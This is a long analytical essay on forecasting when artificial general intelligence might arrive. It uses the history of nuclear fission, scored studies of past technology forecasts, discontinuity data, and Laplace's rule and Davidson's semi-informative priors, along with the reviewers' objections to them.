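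Ord concludes that anyone who knew of fission could discover the chain reaction very easily. He counts two people who thought of it before fission was discovered, Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Landau had the idea independently in 1934 and did little with it. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week.

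The count may leave people out, because Szilard kept his idea quiet and Landau never published his, and others may have had the same idea without leaving a record. After January 1939, much of the world's physics community was also studying a single nucleus, which would speed up any idea about it. Even so, there is a large difference between two people in more than five years and three in about a week.

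Fission was therefore the step that nobody could have dated in advance. Rutherford had predicted the neutron twelve years before James Chadwick found it, which was unusually long notice. The idea of a chain reaction occurred separately to two people within about a year, though neither had an element that would sustain one. But the best experimenters in the field were already producing fission and did not recognise it. Noddack did suggest fission in print, but no one could have told in 1934 that her paper deserved more attention than any other speculation, and a forecaster who consulted the leading authorities would have been told that Fermi had made new elements.

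Russell would have a better example if he placed the surprise at the end of 1938 instead of in 1933. A few weeks before several leading physicists understood that a chain reaction was probably within reach, Szilard, who had spent five years hoping for one, wrote to say that it did not work. Unlike Rutherford, he was not talking down the subject in public, and he had every motive to be optimistic. Popular versions leave this out. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes directly from the street crossing to the 1939 conversation in which Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) begins with Rutherford's remark as a personal challenge to Szilard and then jumps nine years to the first reactor.

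### How much warning there was

The time between the breakthrough and the technology depends on which event counts as the breakthrough. The Chicago Pile ran in December 1942, and the first bomb was ready in mid-July 1945.

| Starting point | Date | Time to the first pile | Time to the first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chadwick finds the neutron | February 1932 | 10 years 10 months | 13 years 5 months |
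| Szilard has the idea of a chain reaction | September or October 1933 | just over 9 years | nearly 12 years |
| Hahn discovers fission | December 1938 | 4 years | 6 years 7 months |
| Szilard and Walter Zinn detect neutrons from fission | March 1939 | 3 years 9 months | 6 years 4 months |
| Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimate that a bomb needs little uranium-235 | February 1940 | 2 years 10 months | 5 years 5 months |
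| The US government commits itself fully | September 1942 | 3 months | 2 years 10 months |

The figure of nearly twelve years overstates the warning. Hardly anyone knew of Szilard's idea, and those who did had good reason to doubt it, because it depended on an element that might not exist. Useful warning began with the discovery of fission, about six and a half years before the bomb and four years before the reactor. These intervals are the values of t − s in the inequality behind the action claim, under which waiting is safe only if t − s is at least as long as the preparation takes.

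The public had nearly as much notice as the physicists, despite Szilard's efforts to keep the results secret. Joliot-Curie's team reported in *Nature* in March 1939 that fission released neutrons. In April it published a measurement of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high (the accepted figure is about 2.5) but correctly implied that a chain reaction could grow. On 29 April *The New York Times* reported on the possibility of large explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting on fission the same day.

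War shortened the interval. Ord estimates that the American programme had about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment, with spending in the last three more than a hundred times that of the previous three. Separating uranium-235 from the far more common uranium-238 took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget. Without an enemy who might build the bomb first, a government would probably have spent less and taken longer. So the six and a half years are closer to the minimum that the physics and engineering of the day allowed than to the time we would expect in peacetime.

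Experts also disagreed, after the discovery of fission, about how near the bomb was. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, estimated that a bare sphere of uranium-235 would need a mass of 44 tons to sustain a chain reaction. Niels Bohr thought building a bomb would require turning the United States into one huge factory. In February 1940 Frisch and Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and estimated that a pound or two would be enough. This was too low, as the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, but it made a bomb look practical.

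They sent the calculation to the British government in a secret memorandum. Wellerstein told Grace that in 1941 American officials thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort, until a British report changed their minds. The chairman of the American committee had received a copy of that report and filed it away without showing it to his scientists.

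## How often are expert dismissals overturned?

Leading physicists misjudged nuclear energy several times between 1933 and 1941, and people still tell the story because the misjudgments were so striking. This one case can't show how often expert dismissals turn out to be wrong, because hardly anyone retells the cases where the experts were right.

Someone weighing an expert's dismissal would want to know the failure rate of dismissals in general:

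f = overturned dismissals ÷ all dismissals

Anecdotes supply only the numerator of this fraction. Five famous reversals would make f 50 per cent if experts had made ten dismissals, and 0.5 per cent if they had made a thousand. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on behalf of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most of the arguments he had seen about long-range forecasting were "purely anecdotal". He also found past forecasting exercises hard to learn from, partly because forecasters often word their predictions too vaguely to be judged.

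### The famous reversals

The other standard examples come from flight. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in the early 1900s that a practical flying machine would need some new metal or new force of nature, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903 without either. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned such cases into a rule that when a distinguished but elderly scientist calls something impossible, he is "very probably wrong". Slate Star Codex quotes the rule at the start of its review of Russell's book. Clarke's rule implies that f is well above one half, which even a long list of reversals cannot establish.

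In *Failures in technology forecasting?*, the researcher Michael Aird questioned how much even the famous cases prove. He was replying to Ord and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had both relied on them. Wright made his remark in private, and only once in many years of work, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts publish. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent for a chain reaction, which he had first described as a "remote possibility", may not have been a mistake. If a forecaster judges his own uncertainty correctly, about one in ten of the things he rates at 10 per cent will happen. Aird wrote that finding out whether Fermi was such a forecaster would require an unbiased sample of his predictions, not one drawn towards apparent failures.

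Aird also thought Rutherford's error less surprising because the dismissal itself had set Szilard thinking. One commenter argued that the case instead shows how unpredictable technology is, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his remark to provoke the discovery. The commenter added that if dismissals regularly provoked people into refuting them, the biggest risks would come from whatever experts ruled out most firmly. Aird accepted that this can happen, but expected random error and a weak tendency towards accuracy to matter more overall.

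Other readers defended the use of a few cases. One doubted that the flaws Aird had found were worse than those in the average twentieth-century prediction, and warned that a critic can always find a reason not to count a failure. Another cited an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*, in which someone with no idea what a gram is learns a great deal from the weight of one jelly baby picked at random from the packet. But the example depends on the random pick, and nobody picked Rutherford or the Wrights at random. Aird replied that whether the cases were representative mattered more than how many there were.

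Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested a way to estimate a rate from hand-picked cases. If a list of the 100 most important technologies includes aeroplanes and nuclear weapons, and both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies arrive that way. The reasoning is sound, but it gives the share of surprises among technologies that did arrive. This differs from f because a person weighing a dismissal does not yet know whether the technology will arrive.

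### Dismissals that held

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple apparatus at room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, most physicists rejected it within months, and their verdict has stood. Conventional fusion, which needs enormous temperatures, has a sounder basis in physics, but its supporters have repeatedly missed their predicted dates. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but more than 70 years later no power station runs on it.

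In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the items that judges later rated worst were human hibernation (for hours or for months), nuclear explosives for mining and generating power, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. A sceptic who dismissed any of these in 1967 would have been right, but the dismissal would not have become a well-known story.

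The blog post *Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of inventions that people had long expected, which includes flying machines, spaceships and robots as well as immortality, invisibility and teleportation. The post contrasts these with X-rays, which nobody had imagined. No expert could have dismissed X-rays before their discovery, so discoveries of that kind fall outside f.

f also depends on which dismissals we count. If we include every rejected design for a perpetual-motion machine, f falls towards zero. It rises if we count only dismissals of goals that no law of physics forbids and that many capable people are pursuing. Russell would place AGI among these goals, since brains already do what the machine would have to do, just as birds flew before aeroplanes. No one appears to have checked how often dismissals of this narrower kind were overturned.

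### Forecasts that somebody scored

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) comes closest to measuring f. It compares predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Wise found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions of change and predictions that things would stay as they were. If the two kinds were about equally accurate, roughly half or more of the predictions of no change failed.

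This finding is less precise than it sounds. There could be a real difference of moderate size even though Wise found no significant one. A prediction that things will stay the same can also be broader than the dismissal of a named invention. And Wise was writing 36 to 86 years after the predictions, which gave them plenty of time to fail. He also found that general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it.

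Other researchers have scored longer lists, though mostly of things that forecasters expected to happen. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1. They counted a technology as available if a working system had been qualified in tests, offered for sale or put to operational use in any developed country. Kott and Perconti also summarise two earlier studies, by Fye and colleagues and by Parente and Anderson-Parente.

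| Scored by | Forecasts | Share judged right | Dismissals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | Predictions by Americans, 1890–1940 | under 50% | predictions that the status quo would continue |
| Albright | 100 innovations listed in 1967 for 2000 | about 45% | none |
| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 scenarios for mental health care, made in 1981 for 2011 | 72% | nine |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technology forecasts, 11 or more years ahead | 14% | none |
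| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts for 2020 | 76% | four |

The scoring rules account for much of the spread. Fye's team accepted a forecast only if its date was off by no more than 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so an event predicted 20 years ahead had to happen between years 14 and 26. Kott and Perconti first turned cautious statements ("possible, if sufficient progress is made") into flat predictions, and the Army scientists then only had to decide whether each technology existed yet.

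Two of the studies do contain explicit dismissals, but neither gives a clear figure. Parente and Anderson-Parente examined nine scenarios that forecasters had said would happen and nine they had said would not. Five of the 18 predictions were wrong, so between none and five of the nine dismissals failed over 30 years, and f could be anywhere from 0 to 56 per cent. The four dismissals in Kott and Perconti all come from one book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, which is too small a sample to support a rate. He thought, for instance, that laser weapons would not be available on vehicles or aircraft, and that networks would not be able to carry images on the battlefield. Two other authors in the same collection predicted laser weapons on aircraft, so experts disagreed even about what to dismiss.

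Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies that forecasters failed to predict, which they call a "profound limitation" of their study and of the field. Those missed technologies matter most here, because a forecaster could score 76 per cent on the technologies he named and still miss the one that decided a war.

Across the studies, forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate than forecasts in other fields. Albright's judges accepted about 80 per cent of them, against less than half in other fields. Kott and Perconti found 87 per cent accuracy for sensing, computing and communications, and 65 per cent for weapons, vehicles and armour. Albright thought this was because computing in 1967 already had steady trends of growing capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend. This gives some support to forecasts that AI will keep improving along its present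 path. It is much less useful for predicting an idea that no existing trend leads up to, which is the case Russell is worried about.

Muehlhauser also checked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their 100 forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of them. They then added 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have put the original 100 higher still, but only about 45 came true. Overconfidence in predicting advances doesn't show that experts are equally overconfident when they dismiss them, though it would be odd if the same people were careful only when pessimistic.

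### Sudden jumps

Szilard's story is also about speed, and the best evidence on how often technology leaps ahead comes from *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group searched 38 technological trends for jumps and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it was worth. Ten events, including nuclear weapons, clearly amounted to more than a century of progress.

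Over about a thousand years, chemists raised the power of explosives from about half that of the same weight of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. But nuclear weapons brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, on a rough comparison that omits the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost roughly $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,400 a ton.

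In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that the work of producing uranium and plutonium explains part of the bomb's suddenness. Another replied that people make jumps disappear from history by choosing a convenient metric and time window. Both have a point, since cost matters to a government buying explosives in bulk but doesn't capture what it meant for the people of Hiroshima that one aircraft could carry such a weapon.

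Thirty-two per cent of the trends included at least one of these large jumps. On average, each trend had about one jump every thousand years, and the jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of all progress. Grace treats the 32 per cent as an upper limit for an ordinary trend, because the group had picked many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps. The yearly rate, by contrast, is biased downwards, because most of the jumps happened after 1800 and the average includes the long period before that, when jumps were rare.

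Kokotajlo suggested using this collection as a fairer sample than the famous anecdotes, and checking how many of the jumps had surprised people at the time. Grace's descriptions allow a rough count. The transatlantic telegraph followed repeated public attempts, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight resulted from a race for a newspaper's prize. Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles by comparing the speeds of rockets and aeroplanes. The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel seems to have built the giant ship *Great Eastern* mainly because he thought it was a good idea.

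Only two of the ten clearly came from science that experts had ruled out or had not thought of. One was the bomb, which even physicists did not generally think possible a few years before its use, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* The other was a superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance. Physicists thought their 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit, and the next year a related material did so at over 90 kelvin.

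The superconductor is a better example of an overturned dismissal than Rutherford's speech. For nearly 30 years, experts believed a theory that seemed to rule out the result, and it failed in about a year. The discovery was also largely harmless, which may be why few people outside physics tell the story.

A trend can jump even when there was warning. Aeroplanes had been flying for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic non-stop, and the record for crossing speed jumped only because their range had become long enough. Some major surprises produced no jump. Penicillin changed medicine, but Grace's group found no sudden break in deaths from syphilis, one of its main uses.

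### The record in AI

The best-known failed forecasts about AI were too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that the field has repeatedly been over-hyped. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of the dates were about 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Wise had found a similar lack of difference between experts and non-experts in another set of forecasts.

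More recently, experts have erred by being too pessimistic about AI. Many specialists thought a computer was about ten years from beating a professional at the board game Go when DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in 2015. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and people with strong forecasting records how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Both groups put the chance below 10 per cent on average, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

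Researchers succeeded largely by extending methods they already had, so these forecasters had underrated a trend rather than failed to foresee a new idea. The two AI measures in Grace's collection fit this pattern. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend. Grace notes that two trends are very few. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* argues more generally that the bomb's jump came from moving from chemical to nuclear energy, with no energy source in between, and that this has "no obvious analog in AI".

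### What rate the evidence supports

Nobody has measured how often dismissals of the kind at issue in AI are overturned. The evidence suggests that, over several decades, experts who say a technology will not come are wrong often enough to make their dismissals poor protection. Wise's figures suggest that roughly half of such dismissals are wrong, with wide uncertainty. This is good support for the possibility claim, and better than the 1933 story, because Wise did not choose his predictions for being wrong.

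Over periods of a few years, the evidence favours the critics. AI Impacts picked trends partly for their jumps, yet still found large jumps to be rare, and only two of the ten it found came from a discovery that experts had not seen coming. The warning claim therefore describes something that has happened but does not usually happen. The record supports a prediction that AGI will not arrive within five years better than a prediction that it will not arrive within fifty. The exception is if current methods are enough to reach AGI, because the steady trends in computing then count against the five-year prediction.

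If specialists are little better than laymen at dismissing technologies, they are probably little better at predicting their arrival. Simon and Minsky, who were too optimistic about AI, knew the field as well as Rutherford knew the nucleus. A sceptic who discounts the optimism of today's AI researchers for this reason can't fairly rely on their doubts.

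## How can an unforeseen breakthrough be given a probability?

Russell asks his readers to allow for an idea that nobody has had yet. A forecaster can't estimate how likely it is by listing the remaining steps, because nobody knows what they are. Past forecasts also give little reason to trust experts' guesses in either direction. But the forecaster knows how long people have been trying without success, and roughly how long comparable efforts have taken.

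Both facts are evidence about the hazard rate, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the chance that the event happens within m years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵐ

A hazard rate of 1 per cent a year gives an 18 per cent chance over 20 years and a 63 per cent chance over a century. Physicists can measure the hazard rate of a radioactive atom by watching many identical atoms. A breakthrough happens only once, so a forecaster has to treat its hazard rate as unknown and assign probabilities to the possible values.

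### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out one way to do this. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, introduces it with Laplace's example of a person who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. Laplace assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise and that, before the first day, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the chance of another is then (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2).

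For an event that has failed to happen for n years, the same reasoning puts the chance of another failure next year at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). To get the chance of m more failures, multiply (n + 1)/(n + 2) by (n + 2)/(n + 3) and so on. Almost everything cancels and leaves (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1), so the chance of success within m more years is

P = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Suppose someone had applied this rule to atomic energy in September 1933. Rutherford and Soddy were writing about the energy in atoms in 1903, so n is 30, and the first bomb came about 12 years after the Leicester speech. The rule gives 12 ÷ 43, or about 28 per cent. A person who knew no physics and had only counted the years would have thought atomic energy unlikely within 12 years, but would not have dismissed it as moonshine.

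That figure depends partly on hindsight, because nobody in 1933 had a reason to ask about 12 years in particular. It depends more on the choice of 1903 as the starting year. If serious work began when Cockcroft and Walton split lithium in 1932, n is 1 and the chance is 86 per cent. If it began with the alchemists, say in 1500, the chance is under 3 per cent. Each starting point is defensible, and the rule provides no way to choose between them.

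The usual start date for AI research is 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. After 70 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives it a 22 per cent chance of arriving in the 20 years from 2026. Davidson discusses several other start dates, and the rule gives very different answers for them.

| Effort began in | Reason for the date | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
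| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 43% |
| 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop | 22% |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 20% |
| 1650 | Philosophers tried to represent reasoning with symbols | 5% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to save themselves work | 0.3% |

### Why Davidson starts lower

Davidson defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. He asked how likely it was to be developed by the end of 2036. According to a note in the current web edition of Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he chose that date to compare his figure with Holden Karnofsky's. In 2016 Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years above 10 per cent.

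Laplace's rule, applied at the end of 2020, gives 20 per cent. Davidson rejected this because the rule implies that in 1956, before there was any evidence, the chance of success was one half in the first year and 91 per cent within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and anyone could have known that in 1956. Because the rule starts with far too high a probability, its estimate is still too high after 64 years without success.

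The rule's answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, even if nothing about AI research changes. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 91 per cent if each attempt lasts a year, 83 per cent if it lasts two years and 99 per cent if it lasts a month.

Davidson kept Laplace's method but replaced its starting assumption, or prior, which is a probability held before considering certain evidence. He called his prior "semi-informative" because it draws on general knowledge about ambitious technologies but ignores how AI works and how good it has become. He asks the reader to imagine going into isolation in 1956 and receiving one message a year giving the size of the research effort and confirming that AGI has not yet arrived. Epoch AI's illustrated guide, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), describes the underlying model as a sequence of Bernoulli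 trials, which are attempts that either succeed or fail.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first attempt succeeds. If it is 1/N, and the other settings match Laplace's, the formula becomes

P = m ÷ (n + m + N − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again, which amounts to starting with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Setting N to 300 raises the number of imaginary failures to 299. Davidson's central value is 1/300, so the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4 per cent. On this assumption, there was an even chance in 1956 that AGI would take more than 299 years.

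He based the value on four reference classes (groups of comparable cases). He most trusted the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 such goals that scientists had reached, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusted for having listed only successes. This gave him an optimistic value of 1/50 and a conservative one of 1/300. Another class was technology that transforms work and society, which has arrived so rarely that he would not go above 1/130. A third was the set of transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If he gave each of them a high first-trial probability, the model would predict an implausible number of revolutions in the next decade, so he set an upper limit of about 1/100.

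The fourth class, mathematical conjectures, is the closest to a single missing idea. AI Impacts studied how long notable conjectures stay unsolved and found that an open one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson thought this class had the best data but was the least relevant, since proving a theorem is unlike building AGI. At that yearly rate, an idea would have an 11 per cent chance of turning up within 20 years.

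He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The lower starting probability makes the choice of start date matter much less, because 70 failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a few hundred. With a starting probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI in the 20 years from 2026 from 5.1 to 5.8 per cent. Under Laplace's rule, the same move nearly doubles the chance.

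Davidson therefore rejects the common argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for so long. By his calculation, those failures alone can't reduce the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 per cent. Anyone who gives a lower figure must have expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

His central assumption would have predicted atomic energy poorly, though. After 30 years of failure, setting N at 300 gives a 3.5 per cent chance of success within the next 12 years, compared with Laplace's 28 per cent. Things with a 3.5 per cent chance do happen, so this one case can't show that the prior is wrong. Testing it would mean applying it to many technologies. Davidson suggested using a list of things that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, but he left the work to others.

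### From 4 per cent to 8

The 4 per cent figure comes from counting each calendar year as one attempt, however many people were working on AI. Davidson also tried measuring attempts by effort. In one version, he counted each 1 per cent increase in the total years of work AI researchers had ever done as an attempt. In another, he counted each 1 per cent increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Because both quantities were growing fast, many attempts would take place by 2036. His central estimate rose to 8 per cent using research work and to about 15 per cent using computation.

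He then averaged over the versions, with a 10 per cent starting weight on AGI being impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had assigned a high probability to AGI before 2020. His central estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1 and 18 per cent. His central estimate for 2100 was 20 per cent.

Davidson warned that the model leaves out the actual state of AI and so makes AGI look too likely in the next few years. He calculated that someone who was sure in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2025 should lower the 8 per cent to 4.6. Since 2025 has now passed, the lower figure is the better starting point today, although it still depends on forecasts of researcher numbers and spending that he made around 2020. It also takes no account of what AI systems can do now, which many people consider the most important evidence.

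### What the reviewers objected to

*Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), by the economist Robin Hanson, one of three academic reviews that accompany Davidson's report, opens with a complaint about presentation. An ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions in the introduction, so a reader who trusts the authors can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, readers must search the whole text for the assumptions. They matter here because changing Davidson's first-trial probability alone can move the chance of AGI by 2036 from about 12 per cent to half of one per cent.

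Another reviewer called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he would not bet on its conclusions. He objected to expressing this kind of uncertainty as a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a one-half probability of heads, although we know much more about the first. He wanted Davidson to use several weighted probability estimates and a decision rule that accounts for how little anyone knows.

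Davidson answered with a toy example. Suppose that investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, and that not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is near in one of five equally plausible forecasts and far in the other four. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, less than the 1 from not investing, so a person who maximises expected value does not invest. The reviewer preferred a rule that minimises the worst regret. Investing when AGI is far loses 1, while not investing when it is near loses 2, so a person who follows that rule invests. Davidson accepted that his method of blending forecasts into one number suits only people who maximise expected value.

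The reviewer's other main worry was that the chance of success changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs in sequence, a forecaster would have to recalculate after each one. A government hostile to AI, or a war over it, would also change the chance. He suspected that ten clever people in a room could think of more factors the report had missed.

Outside the formal reviews, one online commenter thought the idea of a "first trial" made no sense for AGI, and that its chance of success could not be used to estimate the chances of later trials. Davidson admits that nobody could have built AGI in the first three years, whatever his model implies. He replies that the trials are only a way to assign probabilities to how much effort AGI might take. He expects that another model with the same starting assumptions about how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure would give an answer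 within a factor of two of his, though he does not regard this as proven. Two other reviewers thought his numbers were too precise, and he agrees that only the first digit is meaningful.

The objections count more against 8 per cent as a forecast than against the range of 1 to 18 per cent. None of these reviewers argued that the chance was negligible, and the one who disliked single estimates said Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any, if there had to be one.

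### How many ideas are missing?

The formulas so far treat AGI as one event. Russell thinks several breakthroughs have to come first, and the arithmetic for several is much less favourable. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that μ is the number expected in the period. The chance of at least k of them is

P = 1 − e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^(k−1)/(k−1)!)

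If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, μ is 2 over 20 years. The table gives results for that rate, and for rates half and twice as high. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the rate, and it assumes that every breakthrough is one that AGI needs.

| Breakthroughs needed | One every 20 years | One every 10 years | One every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 86% | 98% |
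| 2 | 26% | 59% | 91% |
| 3 | 8% | 32% | 76% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5% | 37% |

Two people who agree that breakthroughs come once a decade can therefore arrive at probabilities of 86 and 5 per cent, because one thinks a single idea is missing and the other thinks five are. Someone who doesn't know how many are missing should average the probabilities. Giving equal weight to one, two, three and five missing ideas produces 46 per cent, most of which comes from the cases where only one or two are missing.

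Davidson's report only seems to contradict this. He also modelled AGI as requiring a set of separate achievements, and found that adding more of them made AGI by 2036 slightly more likely. The chance was 4.2 per cent with one achievement, 5.4 with two and 6.9 with a hundred. This happened because he fixed the chance of AGI within the first century of work at about 25 per cent, so adding requirements moved probability from the early decades, when nobody could have met them all, to later ones.

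Davidson also made no assumption about how many achievements were already complete in 2020, and this matters more. In his version with two achievements, if both were still missing in 2020, the formula gives each a chance of 16 ÷ 180 by 2036, so the chance of getting both is about 0.8 per cent. If one was already done, the chance of getting the other is 8.9 per cent. His estimate of 5.4 per cent is a mixture of the two cases. Knowing that several ideas are *still* missing lowers the estimate, but a paradigm sceptic needs a view about what today's systems lack to know that.

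Some sceptics have estimated a probability. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, breaks AGI into necessary steps and multiplies their probabilities. It sets a high bar for AGI, close to Davidson's, of AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The joint probability falls quickly as steps are added, so that ten steps with a 60 per cent chance each, for example, give 0.6 per cent.

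Multiplying in this way is correct only if each probability already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Otherwise a common cause can make the true figure much larger. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that each of the ten steps has a 90 per cent chance of success if it is easy and 30 per cent if it is hard. Taken alone, each step still has a 60 per cent chance. But the chance that all ten succeed is about 17 per cent, nearly 30 times the figure from multiplying the 60 per cents together, and almost all of it comes from the case where AI is easy. Researchers who succeed at one step have learned that AI is probably easy, so their chance at the next step is higher than 60 per cent.

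Davidson points out that his model with several achievements has the same weakness. It treats each achievement as independent, so solving two of them easily gives no reason to expect the third to be easy, an assumption he calls fairly unrealistic. A long list of missing ideas is a good reason to lower the estimate, but multiplying their probabilities together as if the ideas were unrelated lowers it too far.

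### Does the rate stay the same?

The hazard rate of an idea can change abruptly. Ord's count of who thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and when, is crude, but it suggests that the rate rose several hundredfold after physicists heard of fission. No calculation based on the years since 1903 would have predicted that change.

More often the rate changes because the effort does. Davidson's measure of researchers' work uses a standard economic equation for technological progress:

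dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ is positive if earlier discoveries make researchers more productive and negative if they make new ideas harder to find. Over the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology advanced by a roughly steady percentage each year, so economists infer that φ is less than 1.

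Davidson estimated from published papers that AI research was growing by about 11 per cent a year, against 4.3 per cent for American research as a whole. On his measure, attempts at AGI were therefore coming about two and a half times as fast as attempts in a typical field. This growth can't go on for ever, and in one of his calculations the number of AI researchers grows rapidly until 2100 and then stays constant. In that case there is still a 28 per cent chance that AGI takes more than a million years.

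AI systems that do some of the research could raise the rate further by adding to L in the equation. If the extra labour grows with the level of the technology, so that L is proportional to A^λ, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(φ+λ−1). When φ + λ is greater than 1, each advance makes the next one come faster. When it is less than 1, AI still helps, but growth slows as ideas get harder to find. Evidence that AI systems do a lot of the research therefore does not by itself settle whether progress will accelerate in this way, because that depends on the values of φ and λ.

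The work that people still do also limits the gain. If AI systems do a share s of the work k times as fast, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI systems did half of the work instantly and people did the other half at the old pace, research would go only twice as fast. In the table, doubling the rate from one breakthrough a decade to two raises the chance of at least one breakthrough within 20 years from 86 to 98 per cent, but it raises the chance of at least five much more, from 5 to 37 per cent. A faster rate therefore changes the estimate most for the sceptics who think the most breakthroughs are still needed.

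This assumes that faster research produces new ideas in proportion, which may be wrong. AI systems that write code and run experiments speed up what Ord calls grind, but if progress is limited by what he calls insight, it might hardly speed up. Fermi's team misread the results of its uranium experiments, and running them ten times as fast would have produced more results without correcting the mistake.

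## Should doubt about current methods lower estimates of catastrophe?

The chance of an unpredictable breakthrough matters only if current methods can't reach AGI. If they can, the danger comes from companies continuing what they already do. An estimate of the risk has to cover both cases and give a probability to each.

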